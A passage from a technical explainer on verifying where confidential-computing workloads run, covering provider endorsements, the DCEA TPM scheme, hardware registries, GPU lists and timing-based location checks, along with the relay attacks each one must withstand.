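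Adoption of platform ownership endorsements is at an early stage. In a forum post titled *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel's moderator Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that extracts PIIDs from certificates and reports. The Ritual engineer found no hosting company that signed these endorsements. The engineer writes that without them, a report from a TDX server at the hosting company OVH can't be told apart from one made in an attacker's garage.

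AMD puts the owner's name in its own certificate instead. An AMD processor normally signs reports with a key unique to the chip. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), it can also sign with a VLEK, a key unique to one cloud provider and one combination of firmware versions. AMD derives the VLEK from a secret seed for that provider, and the certificate names the provider in its csp_id field. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* says that ordinary instances sign with a VLEK, while instances on Dedicated Hosts, which are servers reserved for one customer, use the chip's own key.

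A report signed with a VLEK rules out machines outside AWS, provided that AMD issues the keys correctly and AWS keeps its buildings secure. The key can't be used to tell one AWS machine from another. An attacker who extracted a VLEK from one server could presumably sign reports for every server that shares the key until AMD revoked it, whereas a stolen chip key exposes only one processor.

Customers of the large clouds consequently get quite different evidence:

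| Service | What connects a report to the provider |
|---|---|
| AWS, shared servers with SEV-SNP | AMD's certificate for the signing key names AWS |
| Azure, TDX and SEV-SNP | Microsoft certifies a key in the VM's virtual TPM |
| Google Cloud, TDX and SEV-SNP | Google certifies the virtual TPM, but signs nothing that covers the processor's number |
| OVH and OpenMetal, whole servers | Nothing |

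The Ritual engineer reported that Google was working on a way to tie TDX reports to its own machines. Google already signs tokens for customers who run containers in its Confidential Space service.

### A second signature from the data centre

An owner's certificate doesn't show what software runs beneath the VM. An honest owner may still employ an administrator who installs a doctored hypervisor and spies on VMs through side channels, indirect signals such as the timing of memory accesses. *Proof of Cloud* proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which uses the server's TPM as a second source of evidence. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's permanent key, so a TPM signature shows that one of the provider's machines took part. The verifier must still check that the TPM and the confidential VM are in the same machine.

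Rezabek and colleagues want to prevent what they call a mix-and-match attack. The operator runs the VM on a machine whose hardware they can tamper with, and forwards every TPM request to an untampered machine in the cloud. The verifier then gets a genuine CPU report from the operator's machine and a genuine TPM signature from the cloud machine.

In the more demanding version of the scheme, the operator rents a whole server and installs its own hypervisor, while the provider keeps the server in its data centre. The steps are roughly:

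1. As the server starts, a feature of Intel's processors called TXT measures the hypervisor and the program that provides virtual TPMs. It records the results in registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold the approved values.
3. The physical TPM signs a hash of that key.
4. The confidential VM puts the same hash in the report data field of its CPU report.
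5. The verifier checks the CPU report, the TPM signatures and the provider's certificate. It also checks that the virtual TPM and the CPU report contain matching measurements of how the VM started.

If an operator modifies the hypervisor, the registers change and the signing key stops working. If the operator substitutes a signature from another virtual TPM, the hash in the CPU report doesn't match. Rezabek and colleagues also formally prove that an accepted result means the VM and the TPM are on the same machine, even if the operator controls the host's software.

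The proof seems to leave one case unclear. The VM learns the virtual TPM's key through a channel that the operator controls. If the operator connected a VM on its own machine to a virtual TPM in the cloud from the start, the VM would put that TPM's hash in its report, and the hash would match. Comparing measurements is supposed to expose this, but Rezabek and colleagues point out that two machines with identical firmware, kernels and hypervisors record identical values, so a match doesn't prove that there is only one machine.

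The scheme would then depend on the approved software in the cloud refusing to serve a VM elsewhere. The provider could solve this more directly by publishing which processor is in the same machine as which TPM, since the CPU report already identifies the processor. DCEA therefore combines well with owner certificates, and Rezabek and colleagues suggest using it with Intel's endorsements.

In the simpler version of the scheme, the provider runs both the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. The tenant's software compares the measurements, but they are tied to a physical machine only if the provider is honest. The advantage is that this version works on ordinary cloud VMs. Of the five providers that Rezabek and colleagues surveyed, only Google Cloud supported both versions.

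Using a TPM slows the check. Over 500 trials, a signed report took about 0.55 seconds from a hardware TPM and about 0.3 seconds from a virtual one. A TDX report took 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud, and comparing the measurements took 0.2 seconds. Rezabek and colleagues put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. That fits the virtual TPM on Google Cloud, but their own bare-metal machine needed 1.1 seconds for the TDX report alone, so a check there with a hardware TPM would take about 1.9 seconds if the steps ran one after another. This delay is acceptable once per client but would slow the service considerably if repeated for every request. Sakurai adds that depending on a TPM exposes the scheme to attacks on TPMs.

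A customer of DCEA trusts the provider to guard its servers and to certify only its own TPMs, but not to run honest software. Rezabek and colleagues justify this trust by arguing that a provider that attacked its own servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. The argument is persuasive for a large cloud company and ordinary data, but weaker where one secret is very valuable or where a government can compel the provider to cooperate, as the Ritual engineer notes.

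Proof of Cloud is also the name of a separate project for operators who can't or won't sign for themselves. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which includes several blockchain companies, maintains a database of confidential-computing hardware. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes it as a public, append-only registry that maps the ID numbers of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP processors to the facilities that house them, with several members signing each entry. According to *TEE Anchor*, new entries need a majority vote, and the evidence for them can include visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags.

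The alliance has defined three levels of assurance, but only the lowest was operating when the Ritual engineer surveyed it. At that level, people inspect the hardware and confirm who controls it. The second level would add DCEA, and the third would add continuous monitoring. The engineer doubted that inspecting processors one by one could scale and found no public interface for searching the registry. A customer who uses the registry trusts the inspectors and a majority of the members instead of a single cloud company. The assurance from an inspection also depends on what happens to the machine after the inspectors leave.

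### What a list of GPUs would add

All these mechanisms identify a CPU or a TPM. If a verifier checks only a list of CPUs, an operator can still connect an emulated GPU to a listed server and relay GPU Y's report, as in the attack on Intel's composite token.

An owner could certify GPUs in the same way as CPUs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that advanced AI chips contain unique cryptographic identifiers. As with composite tokens, a list that only names the provider's GPUs stops fewer relays than one that also records which computer each GPU is in:

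| What the operator does | List of CPUs | List of the provider's GPUs | List that pairs GPUs with computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges a CPU report on its own server and borrows a report from Y | Fails | Fails unless the provider owns Y | Fails |
| Emulates a GPU on a listed server and borrows a report from a GPU outside the fleet | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Does the same with a GPU in another of the provider's servers | Passes | Passes | Fails |
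| Does the same with a GPU in the same server | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last row is a realistic case. A server often has eight GPUs, and the host may assign each one to a different VM. Any of the other seven could then answer in place of the one the customer's VM is supposed to have. A list can't show which GPU the VM is using, so the measured code in the VM still has to attest its own device.

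Pairing GPUs with computers also creates work for the owner. A technician who replaces a faulty card has to update the list before the server can pass verification again. Unless NVIDIA provides an equivalent of Intel's factory reset, the owner must also revoke a card's entry when selling it.

Registration is itself vulnerable to relay attacks. If the administrator collects GPU reports through the server's own software, compromised software can return a report from a GPU elsewhere. Parno found the same problem with third-party certificates for TPMs. To prevent such a relay, an owner would need to collect the GPU identifiers before the server runs anyone else's software, or match them against the manufacturer's delivery records.

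### Timing the reply

*Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack that a list of known keys can't prevent. An attacker steals a public kiosk computer and replaces it with an impostor that forwards each challenge to the stolen kiosk. The user has the right public key for the kiosk's TPM and the right TPM signs the answer, so the check passes even though the TPM is farther away than the user thinks.

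A verifier can limit that distance by timing the reply, since no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives after time t, the responder needs t_proc to compute it, and signals travel at speed v, then the responder's distance d satisfies

d ≤ v(t − t_proc)/2

The division by two accounts for the round trip. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If 1 millisecond remains after subtracting the processing time, the signal covered at most 200 kilometres, so the responder is at most 100 kilometres away. An attacker could use a radio link to send signals at close to the full speed of light, which raises the limit to 150 kilometres.

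An attacker can add delay but can't remove the signal's travel time, so a fast reply proves that the responder is near. A slow reply could come from a nearby or a distant responder.

The main difficulty is the processing time, t_proc. A verifier can safely set it to zero if the true value is unknown, but for a virtual TPM that needs 300 milliseconds to sign, the limit becomes 30,000 kilometres, which is more than the distance to any point on Earth. Subtracting an expected signing time gives a tighter limit, but every millisecond of error shifts it by 100 kilometres. If the attacker's device signs faster than expected, the attacker can use the time saved for a relay.

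Fink and colleagues dealt with this by timing a series of signatures as a whole. The user's smart card sends a series of challenges, each with a new nonce, and waits for each answer before sending the next. The TPM signs a reading of its own clock at the start and end, so the card needs no clock. The card then compares the total time with measurements made earlier in a safe setting.

In their experiments, 200 TPM signatures took about 149 seconds. The total varied so little that a relay adding more than 0.82 milliseconds would be detectable at the 95 percent confidence level. They calculated that an attacker would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second to forward the 1.5 megabytes of messages without exceeding that delay. This ruled out a wireless link in 2011, and someone inspecting the kiosk could see a cable.

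Data centres now routinely use much faster links, but signals still take time to travel. Spread over 200 exchanges, 0.82 milliseconds allows about 4 microseconds each, or roughly 400 metres of fibre. The measurements were not stable enough to support that limit. The TPM's totals fell into clusters 4 milliseconds apart, and the smart card's into two clusters 0.6 seconds apart. Fink and colleagues used only the largest cluster from each device, and they acknowledge that false alarms are likely. A verifier that had to accept both of the card's clusters would allow 3 milliseconds per exchange, or about 300 kilometres of fibre. Fink and colleagues also timed the card and the TPM separately and never tested a whole exchange or an actual relay.

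### Locating a rented GPU

Interest in timing GPUs comes partly from export controls, because governments want to know whether a chip has left the country where its buyer may use it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes servers at known locations that send messages to a chip and time its authenticated replies. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing the technique with its own servers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that a nearby server can locate a chip very precisely, and that the chip only needs to be able to prove its identity. An attacker who extracts the chip's identity key can answer from anywhere, so better physical protection of the key would make the result more trustworthy. The customer also has to trust whoever runs the servers.

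Many rented GPUs can't sign anything for their tenant. For these, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) combines a physical fingerprint with network timing. A GPU program that needs no special access measures how long each of the chip's processing blocks takes to read from different regions of memory. The blocks are at different distances from the memory, so the results form a pattern that depends on the chip. The program then condenses the measurements and hashes them with its code, its settings and the network evidence into a small certificate that a verifier can check without a GPU.

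The tests covered five GPU models. An RTX 5090's timing pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, with a median variation of 0.09 clock cycles per block. A classifier distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100 percent accuracy. The patterns could also be used to identify the type of chip. The B200 has two dies, and reads that crossed between them took 30 cycles longer, while an older V100 showed no such division.

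The location test used computers at known positions around the world. The round-trip time between each computer and the rented machine gives a circle around that computer that must contain the machine, so a claimed site outside any circle is false. For the B200, 169 computers in the RIPE Atlas measurement network responded, and one reported an impossibly short time. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and excluded all 11 decoy sites. The nearest computer had a round-trip time of 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a circle with a radius of 79 kilometres. No computer was as close to the V100, and the measurements placed it within 270 kilometres of its claimed site. An earlier test with only 30 computers produced a smallest circle of 3,168 kilometres and wrongly accepted Reykjavik as a possible location for a machine in Sofia.

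Alpay and Alpay recognise that timing alone is vulnerable to a relay, because a machine could forward a challenge to a proxy in the right place. They argue that the fingerprint would reveal the relay because the proxy's GPU would have a different pattern. But they compared chips of different models, whereas an operator running a relay would choose the same model. They cite earlier research by others as evidence that identical models can be told apart.

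The second problem is that the GPU takes no part in the timed exchange. For the B200, the measuring computers contacted an open network port, which the host's software answers. The GPU's measurements arrive separately and without a deadline. An operator could put an ordinary server near the claimed site to answer the network messages while the job ran on a GPU elsewhere. Hashing both results into one certificate doesn't show that they came from the same machine. The GPU doesn't sign the pattern either, so an operator who has recorded it could submit it again. Alpay and Alpay describe the method as suitable for cooperative hosts and consider vendor attestation stronger where it exists. The method can catch a careless or mistaken provider, but a determined one could get around it.

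A signed and timed reply from a confidential GPU would avoid the second problem, because only the chip with the right key could answer, but it would locate only that chip. If GPU Y is in the expected city and signs promptly, the verifier learns where Y is but not where the customer's model runs. A nearby relay can therefore pass, which is why Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach expect time limits to reveal only long proxy paths.

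The confidential VM could try to time its own GPU instead, since the two should be in the same case. But if Y is 100 metres away in the same building, a relay over fibre adds only about a microsecond to the round trip, plus any delay from the forwarding equipment. The VM would have to predict, to within that margin, how long its GPU takes to produce a signed report. The operator also controls the hypervisor that schedules the VM, and pauses of a few microseconds are common.
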